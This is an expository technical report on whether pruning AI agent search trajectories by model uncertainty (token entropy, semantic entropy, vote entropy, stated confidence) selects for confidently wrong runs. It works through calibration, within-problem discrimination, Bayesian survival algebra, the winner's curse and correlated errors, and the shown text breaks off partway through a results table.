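# Does Pruning an AI Agent's Search by Model Uncertainty Select for Confidently Wrong Runs?

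## Uncertainty signals and how search uses them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by taking actions, such as querying a database or calling a booking service, and reading each result before taking the next action. A trajectory, or run, is the full sequence of reasoning steps, actions and tool results in one attempt. Single attempts often fail, so developers let an agent try the same task several times, or split one attempt into branches partway through, and continue only some of the attempts or branches. Pruning means dropping a partial or finished trajectory from the search.

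*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a flight-booking agent as its running example. Suppose a customer asks such an agent for a flight "next Friday" and the agent starts eight runs. In three of them, the model's probabilities are divided between two dates, and the agent is about to ask the customer which is right. In the other five, the model is nearly certain of the earlier date, and the agent is proceeding to payment. The budget allows only five runs to continue, and a natural rule is to drop those in which the model is least certain. If the customer meant the later date, this rule drops the three runs in which the agent would have learned that and keeps the five in which it will buy the wrong ticket.

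A run is confidently wrong if it fails despite having low uncertainty on the chosen signal. Each signal is a number computed from the model's outputs. Researchers use several, and the same run can be certain on one signal but uncertain on another.

### Signals from token probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Token entropy measures how widely those probabilities spread. If $P_i(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$, then

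$$H_i = -\sum_j P_i(j)\log P_i(j).$$

With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. If their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, the entropy falls to 0.10.

Average log-probability uses only the tokens that the model actually produced. For an output of $N$ tokens $s_1,\dots,s_N$ and a prompt $x$ it equals

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x).$$

Without the division by $N$, long answers would score worse than short ones just because they multiply more probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this correction has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification. Length remains a problem for agents because their runs vary greatly in length. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that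 a score that varies with length can look predictive only because correctness also varies with length.

Token confidence, as Fu, Wang and colleagues define it in *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), averages over the $k$ most probable tokens at a position:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j).$$

A high value means certainty, which may seem backwards. When one token dominates, the other top tokens have tiny probabilities, and their negative logarithms are large. With $k=2$, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69.

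The mean of $C_i$ over a whole reasoning trace gives one score per run. This mean can hide a short stretch of low confidence among thousands of high-confidence tokens, so Fu and colleagues also average over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens, and call each window's average its group confidence. They then score a trace by its lowest group confidence or by the mean of the lowest tenth. Their "tail confidence" covers only the last part of the trace, where the answer usually appears.

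A sharply peaked distribution may have little to do with the substance of an answer. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined five open-weight reasoning models and found that punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits have higher confidence scores on average than word-like tokens. The later pieces of a word also score higher than its first piece, probably because by then little is left to settle except the spelling. A run with more formatting and numbers can therefore have a higher average confidence without being any more correct.

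### Signals from repeated samples and from asking

Token-level signals mix uncertainty about what to answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to remove the phrasing part. Their method samples several answers to the same question and groups the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other in the context of the question, which a smaller language model trained for that task decides. The entropy is then taken over the groups. For a question $x$ and groups of meaning $c$,

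$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c\mid x)\log P(c\mid x), \qquad P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x).$$

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues replace $P(c\mid x)$ with the share of samples in group $c$. They call this version discrete semantic entropy and report that it performs about as well.

Take ten sampled answers to the question of what the capital of France is. Five read "Paris", four read "It's Paris" and one reads "London". These are three wordings with shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a set of numbers that Kuhn and colleagues use in their own illustration. Before grouping, the entropy is

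$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.94.$$

After grouping, only two meanings remain, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1:

$$-(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.33.$$

About two thirds of the apparent uncertainty came from differences in wording. The grouping can also be wrong. In one case that Farquhar and colleagues describe, it separated answers with a full date from one with only the year, which indicated uncertainty where there was hardly any.

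If all ten answers had been "London", the semantic entropy would have been zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore offer the method only for detecting confabulations, which are wrong answers that are arbitrary and change when the model is sampled again. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Entropy over samples cannot detect a self-consistent error, because the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample.

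Vote entropy carries the same calculation over to actions. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, sample $N$ candidate actions at each step $t$ of a web-browsing agent and use a language model to merge those that amount to the same thing. If $n_t(a)$ samples propose action $a$, its share is $p_t(a)=n_t(a)/N$, and the vote entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_a p_t(a)\log p_t(a).$$

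If the model proposes paying in eight of ten samples and changing the date in the other two, the entropy is 0.50. Lee and colleagues also record the margin between the two most common actions, which is 0.6 here. Lin and colleagues point out that merging actions is harder than merging sentences, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task as well as their meaning.

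Stated confidence is the rating a model gives its own answer when prompted, for example from 0 to 100. A related measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token "1" when asked to rate its answer 0 or 1. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, add the rating request after the finished answer, so it cannot alter the reasoning being rated.

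| Signal | Needs token probabilities | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, average log-probability, token confidence | Yes | Almost none |
| Semantic entropy | Only in its original form | Several full answers, plus grouping |
| Vote entropy | No | Several candidate actions at every step |
| Stated confidence | No | One short prompt |
| P(True) | Yes | One short prompt |

Oh and colleagues observe that most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities, and that repeated sampling becomes prohibitively expensive over long agent runs. Most experiments with token-level signals therefore use open-weight models, whose token probabilities anyone can compute.

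### How the search methods work

Best-of-N sampling generates $N$ complete answers independently and returns the one with the highest score from a reward model, a separate model trained to grade answers. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) identifies the method's main limitation as grading only finished answers, so it can't guide an answer while it is being generated.

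Majority voting also generates $N$ complete answers but returns the most common one. A weighted version adds up the confidence scores for each answer instead of counting votes. A lone correct run can still lose under weighting, even if it has the highest score. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five responses share the same wrong answer with a score of 1 each, and the correct response has a score of 2, so the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2.

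Beam search selects among partial solutions as it generates them. In the version that *AIRL-S* (2025) describes, the model proposes $N$ first steps, a reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best $N/M$. It then samples $M$ continuations from each one kept and repeats until it has $N$ complete solutions. With $N=16$ and $M=4$, the search drops 12 of 16 candidates each round. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), standard beam search scores candidates by log-likelihood, the summed log-probability of the text so far, and later variants replace or supplement this with a learned score. Standard beam search therefore already prunes by the model's own probabilities.

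Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial trajectories over many rounds. Each round walks down the tree to a promising node, adds new steps there, plays them out to an end and passes the result back up to the earlier nodes. To choose a path down, the version in *AIRL-S* picks the child node $n$ with the highest value of

$$\text{UCT} = Q_n + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln V}{v_n}},$$

where $Q_n$ estimates the node's value from rewards, $v_n$ counts the visits to the node, $V$ counts those to its parent, and $w$ sets the weight of exploration. The square-root term is large for nodes with few visits, so the search can come back to a branch that it has neglected. That term is sometimes described as an uncertainty bonus, but it reflects how rarely the search has tried a branch. It contains nothing about the spread of the language model's probabilities.

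Reward models give evaluator scores, which rate how promising a step is. These scores are not uncertainty signals, since a reward model can give a low score to a step that the language model produced with near certainty.

Beam search cannot return to a branch it has dropped. *PAC-CF* (2026), which studies this kind of irreversible pruning, illustrates the danger with a puzzle about combining numbers to reach 24. Only the lowest-scoring of three branches leads to a solution. It holds the numbers 4, 7 and 1, which give $7-1=6$ and then $4\times 6=24$. A search that keeps only the top two branches drops this one and cannot solve the puzzle, however much computation it uses afterwards.

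### Dropping branches, adding branches and setting the budget

Published systems react to uncertainty in ways that point in opposite directions, and descriptions such as "uncertainty-guided search" cover all of them.

Some systems drop uncertain branches. Fu and colleagues stop a reasoning trace as soon as its group confidence falls below a threshold, which they set from sixteen complete traces on the same problem. The flight-booking agent followed this rule, which is the subject of this report.

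Others add branches at the point of uncertainty. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching*, built an agent for online-shop administration that chooses among a thousand simulated tools. At each step it samples ten choices, executes the most common one and records the entropy of the ten. If the run fails, the search returns to the step with the highest entropy and tries a tool that was sampled there but not executed, then moves on to the step with the next highest entropy. *ComfySearch* (2026), an agent that assembles image-generation workflows, branches during the run, without waiting for a failure. It computes a branching probability $\sigma(\alpha+\beta\,\Delta H_t)$, where $\Delta H_t$ is the rise in entropy since the previous step, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between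 0 and 1. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the agent starts an extra branch and continues the existing one unchanged.

A system can also use uncertainty to decide how much computation to use on a step. Lee and colleagues' web agent normally executes the action with the most votes. When the vote is split, it makes an extra model call to an "arbiter", which reasons over the candidate actions and picks one, and the run continues.

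*ECHO* (2026), a method for generating training runs, uses uncertainty for two separate purposes, branching and pruning. It uses entropy and confidence to decide where to branch and how many branches to open, and it terminates a branch if confidence stays below a minimum. Brief uncertainty can therefore lead the search to spend more computation on a branch, even though sustained uncertainty ends it.

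Evidence that search benefits from extra branches or computation at uncertain steps suggests that high-entropy steps are often worth exploring. It is therefore not evidence for pruning, which uses the same entropy signal to abandon runs at those steps. Adding branches can also miss errors, because a step that is wrong but certain gets no alternatives, but it keeps the uncertain runs that might be right.

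### Calibration and ranking

Two properties of a confidence signal matter for selection, and a signal can have one without the other. The first property is calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often the model is right. Let $Y=1$ if an attempt succeeds and $Y=0$ if it fails, and let $c$ be its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The signal is calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid c=p)=p$$

for every value $p$ that it takes. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the departure from this ideal. It sorts $n$ attempts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $m$ by the number of attempts $n_m$ in it:

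$$ECE=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

The result depends somewhat on how the analyst chooses the bins. The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared error of each forecast:

$$BS=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i-Y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. The Brier score also rewards a signal for telling easy cases from hard ones, which ECE does not.

The other property is discrimination, or how well the signal ranks correct attempts above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means ranking no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means incorrect attempts tend to have higher confidence.

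Suppose ten runs include five successes, each with a confidence of 0.99, and five failures, each with 0.95. Every success outranks every failure, so the AUROC is 1. But calibration is very poor, because mean confidence is 0.97 and accuracy is only 0.5. The ECE is 0.47 with bins of width 0.1, and the Brier score is 0.45. If all ten runs instead had a confidence of 0.5, the ECE would drop to zero and the Brier score would improve to 0.25, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5 and the signal would be useless for choosing among the runs. With the original, badly calibrated signal, pruning the lower half by rank removes all five failures, while pruning everything below a fixed cutoff of 0.9 removes nothing. How much calibration matters depends on whether a pruning rule compares runs with each other or with an absolute threshold.

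In real data, too, the best-calibrated score is not always the best at separating correct answers from wrong ones. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six error detectors on four small open-weight models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had the lowest ECE, 0.083, but an AUROC of only 0.527. A measure of agreement between five samples had a higher ECE, 0.372, but a better AUROC, 0.638. Cherif reversed the direction of the semantic-entropy score to get these figures, because the small models' correct answers varied more in meaning than their wrong ones.

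### Comparing attempts at the same problem

AUROC depends on which attempts are compared. Pooled discrimination is how well a signal separates right from wrong attempts across many problems, and within-problem discrimination is how well it does so among attempts at the same problem. Zhou and colleagues show the difference with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to one question are correct, and all ten have a score of 1. Only one response to the other question is correct, and all ten have a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9 because the score identifies the easy question, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5 because identical scores give no information about which response to trust.

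A perfectly calibrated confidence score can still be useless for choosing between answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that answers easy questions correctly 95 per cent of the time and hard ones 5 per cent of the time. It assigns a confidence of 0.95 to all its answers to easy questions and 0.05 to all its answers to hard ones. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score. In their experiments with nine open-weight models, the best-calibrated of four confidence measures was the least useful for weighting votes.

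Pooling results from different kinds of task can hide a real signal as well as create a spurious one. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026), a study of the language model DiffusionGemma, found that lower entropy went with correct answers on grade-school mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.749. When the analysis pooled different kinds of task, the AUROC fell to 0.437, as though lower entropy went with wrong answers. The kinds of task differed in accuracy and typical entropy, and those differences hid the pattern within mathematics.

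Published within-problem figures also need care because their definitions vary. Zhou and colleagues compute an AUROC for each question, counting ties as half, and then average over questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues pool all pairs of one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, so questions with more such pairs carry more weight, and they count ties as zero. A signal that never varies within a question would score 0.5 on the first measure and zero on the second. Both measures leave out questions on which every response is right or every response is wrong, where no choice among the responses could change the outcome.

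Sibling runs branch from the same task and share its difficulty, so the part of an uncertainty signal that reflects difficulty shifts all of them together and does not help rank them. Pruning therefore depends on within-problem discrimination, which is how well the signal separates successes from failures among runs of the same task. If this is at chance, pruning by confidence does no better than discarding runs at random. If it is below chance, pruning tends to raise the share of failures among the survivors, even when discrimination pooled across tasks looks excellent. Pooled discrimination matters for other decisions, such as which tasks to abandon or hand to a person.

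Even with good within-problem discrimination, the most confident run can be a failure. Suppose that five of ten sibling runs succeed. One failure has the highest confidence, and the other four failures rank below every success. The success ranks higher in 20 of the 25 pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.8. Keeping the five most confident runs preserves four successes and one failure, which is much better than chance, but keeping only the most confident run preserves the failure and discards every success.

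## What probability theory says about selecting by confidence

The worry that pruning by confidence selects for confidently wrong runs combines two claims. The first is that pruning increases the share of remaining errors that are confident. The second is that it increases the share of remaining runs that are wrong. The first can be true even when pruning lowers the error rate.

A rule that drops hesitant runs more often than confident ones will normally drop hesitant errors more often than confident errors, so confident errors become a larger share of the errors that remain. This follows almost directly from the rule's definition, but it can fail if there were no hesitant errors to drop, or if an analyst judges confidence by a different signal from the one the rule used. Even an excellent rule has this effect. If it removed 59 of 60 errors and the one left was confident, the share of confident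 errors would be 100%. In practice, a later check using the same signal can no longer find the confident errors that remain.

### When pruning lowers the error rate

Take all the runs on one task. Let $p$ be the share that are correct, $t$ the chance that a correct run survives pruning, and $f$ the chance that a wrong run survives. A fraction $pt$ of the runs are correct and survive, and a fraction $(1-p)f$ are wrong and survive. By Bayes' rule, the share of correct runs among the survivors is

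$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{kept})=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

The same result in terms of odds is

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{kept})}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{kept})}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}.$$

Pruning multiplies the odds of a correct run by $t/f$, so it lowers the error rate exactly when $t$ exceeds $f$.

Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, prove the same result for a related decision: whether a system that has voted among several sampled answers should give the winning answer or abstain. They write the gain in accuracy in a form equivalent to

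$$\frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

In one of their tests, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B's accuracy on hard competition mathematics rose from 53 to 83 per cent when it answered only 55 per cent of the problems. That gain came from choosing which problems to answer. For pruning sibling runs, $t$ and $f$ must instead describe correct and wrong runs on the same task, and they may differ much less.

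Both chances also depend on the cutoff. In the earlier example of ten sibling runs with an AUROC of 0.8, keeping the top five gives $t=0.8$ and $f=0.2$, but keeping only the top run, which failed, gives $t=0$ and $f=0.2$.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that stricter confidence cutoffs can steadily lower accuracy. They define a prediction's margin as its confidence if it is correct and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. For normally distributed margins, and for a wider family of symmetric distributions, accuracy rises with the cutoff if the model is right more than half the time and falls if it is right less than half the time. If normally distributed margins have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.5, 69 per cent of predictions are correct, and keeping only those with confidence above 1 raises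 accuracy to 82 per cent. With a mean of −0.5, the same cutoff lowers accuracy from 31 to 18 per cent. Jones and colleagues observed such a fall in an image classifier for hair colour, on the group of photographs where it was least accurate.

Pruning by confidence may therefore do the most harm on hard tasks. But low accuracy alone does not cause harm, because the result depends on symmetry. If a model's confidence is usually low when it is wrong, pruning can help even when most runs fail.

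### One round of pruning and five

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on a task. Forty are correct, and each has a 0.6 chance of surviving a round of pruning. Fifteen are confidently wrong, and each has a 0.8 chance of surviving. The other 45 are wrong with low confidence, and the rule always drops them. The average survival rate is then $t=0.6$ for correct runs and $f=(15\times 0.8+45\times 0)/60=0.2$ for wrong ones.

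One round leaves an average of 24 correct runs and 12 confidently wrong ones. The correct share of runs rises from 40 to 67 per cent, but confident errors rise from 25 to 100 per cent of all errors.

From then on $f$ is 0.8, because pruning has removed the low-confidence errors, while $t$ is still 0.6. Each further round lowers the correct share, which is 39 per cent after five rounds, slightly worse than with no pruning.

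Now suppose half of the correct runs have a 0.9 chance of surviving each round and the other half have a 0.3 chance. The average chance is still 0.6, so the result of the first round is the same, but the results of later rounds are different.

| Rounds | Correct runs left (all 0.6) | Confidently wrong runs left | Correct share (all 0.6) | Correct share (half 0.9, half 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
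| 0 | 40 | 15 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 24 | 12 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 14.4 | 9.6 | 60% | 65% |
| 3 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 53% | 66% |
| 4 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 46% | 68% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 39% | 71% |

A run that survives each round with probability $q$ survives $n$ rounds with probability $q^n$. Correct runs with $q = 0.3$ soon disappear, while those with $q = 0.9$ outlast wrong runs with $q = 0.8$. With enough rounds, whether most survivors are correct or wrong depends on the most confident runs of each kind.

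This calculation assumes that each run has a fixed type and that each round is an independent draw. Independent draws are plausible if the search scores a new part of each run in each round. If it applied the same cutoff to the same scores, a second round would drop nothing. Fixed types are a stronger assumption, because a tool result can correct a mistaken run and a sound run can go wrong later.

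The result also depends on how a search combines repeated checks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) also gives each candidate a fixed chance of passing a check, but accepts a candidate if it passes most of its checks. With enough checks, this accepts every run whose chance is above 0.5. In the first version of the example, all 40 correct runs and the 15 confidently wrong ones would survive, so 73 per cent of the survivors would be correct. In the version with mixed correct runs, only 20 correct runs would survive with the 15 wrong ones, and the correct share would be 57 per cent. Majority checking therefore does better than repeated pruning when the correct runs are all alike, but worse when some of them are very confident.

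Wrong answers that pass most checks are common in Iyengar's data. The checks are verdicts from eight language-model judges. These are evaluator scores, but the same algebra applies. Of 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, a third passed at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority verdict from nine judge calls instead of a single call changed the final success rate on these problems by between −0.3 and 0.1 percentage points. On science questions, where the judges' errors were less persistent, it raised the rate by as much as 4.8 points.

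If a reliable test can identify a correct run at the end, the search needs only one correct run to survive, whatever share of the survivors is correct. Five rounds of pruning reduce the 40 correct runs to about three. On a task with only two correct runs, each with a 0.6 chance of surviving each round, five rounds would eliminate both with a probability of 0.85. Pruning therefore helps such a search only if the computation it saves goes into new runs. But new runs can multiply errors. Beam search replaces dropped candidates with continuations of the survivors. Refilling the 36 first-round survivors to 100 this way, in the same proportions, would give 33 confidently wrong runs, up from 15.

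### The winner's curse

When an agent keeps only the highest-scoring run, that run's score also tends to be too high, even if scores are right on average. Suppose each score equals the run's true quality plus random noise that averages to zero. A run is more likely to come first if its noise is positive. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, and economists call its counterpart in auctions the winner's curse.

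The effect grows with the number of candidates. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, if all options are equally good and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is about 0.85 too high with three options and about 2 too high with thirty. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, proved limits on this overestimate for noise of any shape. For three independent scores, the limit is 1.0.

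If all the scores are equally noisy, the highest-scoring run is still the best bet, even if its score is inflated. The choice can go wrong when some scores are noisier than others. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many it holds. One box is labeled 50, which is almost exact. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their estimates are very noisy and the highest is 60, so choosing the box with the highest label yields fewer coins. Something similar may happen with runs of different lengths. A short run's mean confidence averages fewer tokens, so it is probably noisier, and short runs would then be overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

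Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, apply the winner's curse to beam search. They assume that exactly one of $n$ candidates is correct, that its true quality is higher than the others' by $\Delta$, and that every score has independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best score among the wrong candidates is then too high by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$, while the correct candidate's score has no such inflation. The inflation exceeds the quality gap once $n$ is larger than

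$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This limit is about 8 candidates if the gap is twice the noise, and about 91 if it is three times the noise.

The experiments tested three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 reasoning questions. When the search chose steps by perplexity, a confidence measure based on average log-probability, a beam of width four did no better than a single sample. Qwen's accuracy hardly changed, Mistral's fell by 3.9 points and Llama's fell by 5.4. When a reward model scored the steps instead, all three models improved by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

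The contrast between the two scorers is informative, but the winner's curse cannot explain a fall in accuracy below single sampling. Under the stated assumptions, a random candidate has a $1/n$ chance of being correct, and the highest-scoring candidate has at least that chance. The limit on useful width comes from assuming that every additional candidate is wrong. A real fall would suggest that perplexity favoured wrong steps or was noisier for some candidates. Llama's fall could also be due to chance, since its standard error at width four was 3.4 points.

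If the share of correct candidates stays at $p$ as the pool grows, the result depends on the very highest scores. Let $g_c(y)$ and $g_w(y)$ be the densities of score $y$ among correct and wrong runs. Iyengar shows that, as the pool grows, the chance that the top-scoring run is correct approaches the value of

$$\frac{p\,g_c(y)}{p\,g_c(y)+(1-p)\,g_w(y)}$$

at the upper end of the scores, provided it settles to a limit there. With equal normal noise and a higher mean for correct runs, the limit is 1, so more candidates always help. With heavy-tailed noise, which produces extreme values more often, the limit can be as low as $p$, which is no better than picking at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar contrast for selection by reward scores, assuming that the error is independent of true quality. They think this assumption probably fails in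 practice.

A signal can also rank most runs well but fail among those with the highest scores. Suppose 40 per cent of all runs are correct, and 1 per cent of correct runs and 2 per cent of wrong runs reach the maximum score. In a very large pool, the selected run would then be correct only 25 per cent of the time, however well the signal ranks the other runs.

### Noise and shared bias

Averaging several scores reduces noise but leaves any error that the scores have in common. If $k$ scores have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

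$$\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right].$$

The variance of the average cannot fall below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many scores there are. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the example of twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. It still cuts random noise to 29 per cent of a single judge's, so the average is very stable but almost as biased as one judge.

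Repeated samples from one model can be just as closely related. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.70 to 0.95 between errors on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. Even at 0.70, the samples are equivalent to at most about 1.4 independent ones, however many are drawn.

A bias in the model's confidence harms the ranking of runs on a task only if it favours some answers over others. If a flight-booking agent's model habitually reads "next Friday" as the earlier date, every run that follows this reading gets the same undeserved confidence, so sampling more runs will not expose the mistake.

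Using different models helps only as far as their errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models scored 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Weaker models may explain part of the vote's shortfall, so the 87 per cent figure is more direct evidence of shared bias.

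### A precedent in machine translation

Machine translation researchers met a similar problem years earlier. Their systems used standard beam search, which looks for the output with the highest total log-probability. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that translation quality peaked at beam widths of 30 to 50 in almost all cases and dropped with wider beams, even though wider beams find more probable outputs.

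Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used exact search to find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Because adding a word always lowers the total log-probability, the search could safely discard any partial translation whose total was already below that of the best complete one so far. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation. Beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3, even though it missed the most probable output for 58 per cent of the sentences, while exact search scored 2.1. The most probable output was an empty translation for 52 per cent of the sentences.

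Length explains much of this result. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) gives the example of a 20-word translation with an average log-probability of −0.40 per word. Its total is −8.0, which is higher than the empty output's −8.94. Label smoothing, a training technique that makes a model's probabilities less extreme, lowers the average by about 0.05 per word. That brings the total down to −9.0, so the empty output now scores higher. When Stahlberg and Byrne divided the totals by length, exact search scored 36.4 on a subset of the sentences, compared with 27.2 without the division and 37.0 for ordinary beam search. This precedent is therefore more reason to distrust summed log-probabilities than confidence scores that average over tokens.

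Selecting by probability has other problems even when outputs are the same length. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) describes an experiment with fixed-length outputs in which human ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell. It also cites evidence that wide beams often find translations with an unlikely opening and an almost certain continuation. For example, one token with a probability of 0.1 followed by nineteen at 0.99 has a total log-probability of −2.5, which is higher than the −3.3 for twenty tokens at 0.85. An agent's run could likewise score well if it makes one unlikely wrong choice and then carries out routine steps.

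Later explanations focus on how many good outputs a task allows. Translation models spread their probability over many acceptable sentences, so even the most probable one has only a small share. *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) notes that the problem does not seem to affect word inflection, a task that nearly always has one correct answer. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode* (2022) draws a similar contrast between grammar correction and translation. By analogy, confidence may be a better guide to a short numerical answer than to a long run that could succeed in many ways.

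### What only measurements can settle

None of these results gives the values of $t$ and $f$ for a real agent. Those values depend on the model, the task, the signal, the cutoff and when pruning happens, since confidence in a single step may predict little about the whole run. The logs of a pruned search are not enough to estimate them, because they record outcomes only for the runs that were kept. An experimenter also has to finish some of the runs that the rule would have dropped and check how many are correct.

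Assessing repeated pruning also requires knowing whether the same wrong runs stay confident from one round to the next, and assessing the choice of a single winner requires data on the highest scores, which are rare. A search can guard against some ranking errors by keeping branches that score only slightly below the best, and *PAC-CF* uses data to decide how large a gap to allow. But if the wrong runs score far above the correct ones, the search would have to allow such a large gap to keep the correct runs that it would prune very little.

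## Tests of entropy as an error signal on single questions

Most measurements of how well entropy detects errors come from fixed sets of short factual questions. The experimenter grades one answer to each question, computes an uncertainty score for it, and calculates a single AUROC across all the questions.

### Errors that change from sample to sample

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open-weight chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Their five question sets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and school arithmetic. For each question they graded one answer generated at a low temperature, which makes a model's most probable tokens even more likely to be chosen. They then sampled ten answers at a higher temperature to compute the entropy.

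Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. In a typical success, semantic entropy flagged LLaMA 2 Chat 70B's wrong answers about STARD10, a protein that transports lipids. The model described it as a regulator of a growth pathway in one answer, of the cell's skeleton in another, and of genetic recombination in a third.

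Longer texts need an extra step, because two samples of a biography may cover different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 little-documented people and extracted 150 factual claims. A language model turned each claim into questions it would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy of those answers detected false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate only once the methods rejected the most doubtful fifth of the claims.

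These AUROC figures count every wrong answer. That includes consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data, which semantic entropy is not designed to detect. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the internal-state classifier can detect some consistent errors but still did worse than semantic entropy. They conclude that arbitrary errors were a main type of error in these models, all from 2023.

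### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues tested arbitrary and repeated errors separately in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They first generated a model's greedy answer by taking the most probable token at every position. If that answer was wrong, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 samples matched the greedy answer in meaning, and inconsistent otherwise.

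A model that gives the same wrong answer in 15 samples may still be able to give the correct one. If it has a 10 per cent chance of answering correctly in each sample, all 15 will be wrong 21 per cent of the time.

For each model and question set, Tan and colleagues built two test sets. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors in one set and all inconsistent errors in the other. Both sets had the same number of errors, and half the answers in each were correct. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science questions, and from TriviaQA. The four open-weight models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. The signals included a probe, a small neural network that learns from graded examples to predict errors from a model's internal state at the last token of its answer.

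| Signal | AUROC on inconsistent errors, Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ | AUROC on self-consistent errors, Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ | Range on self-consistent errors, all models and question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
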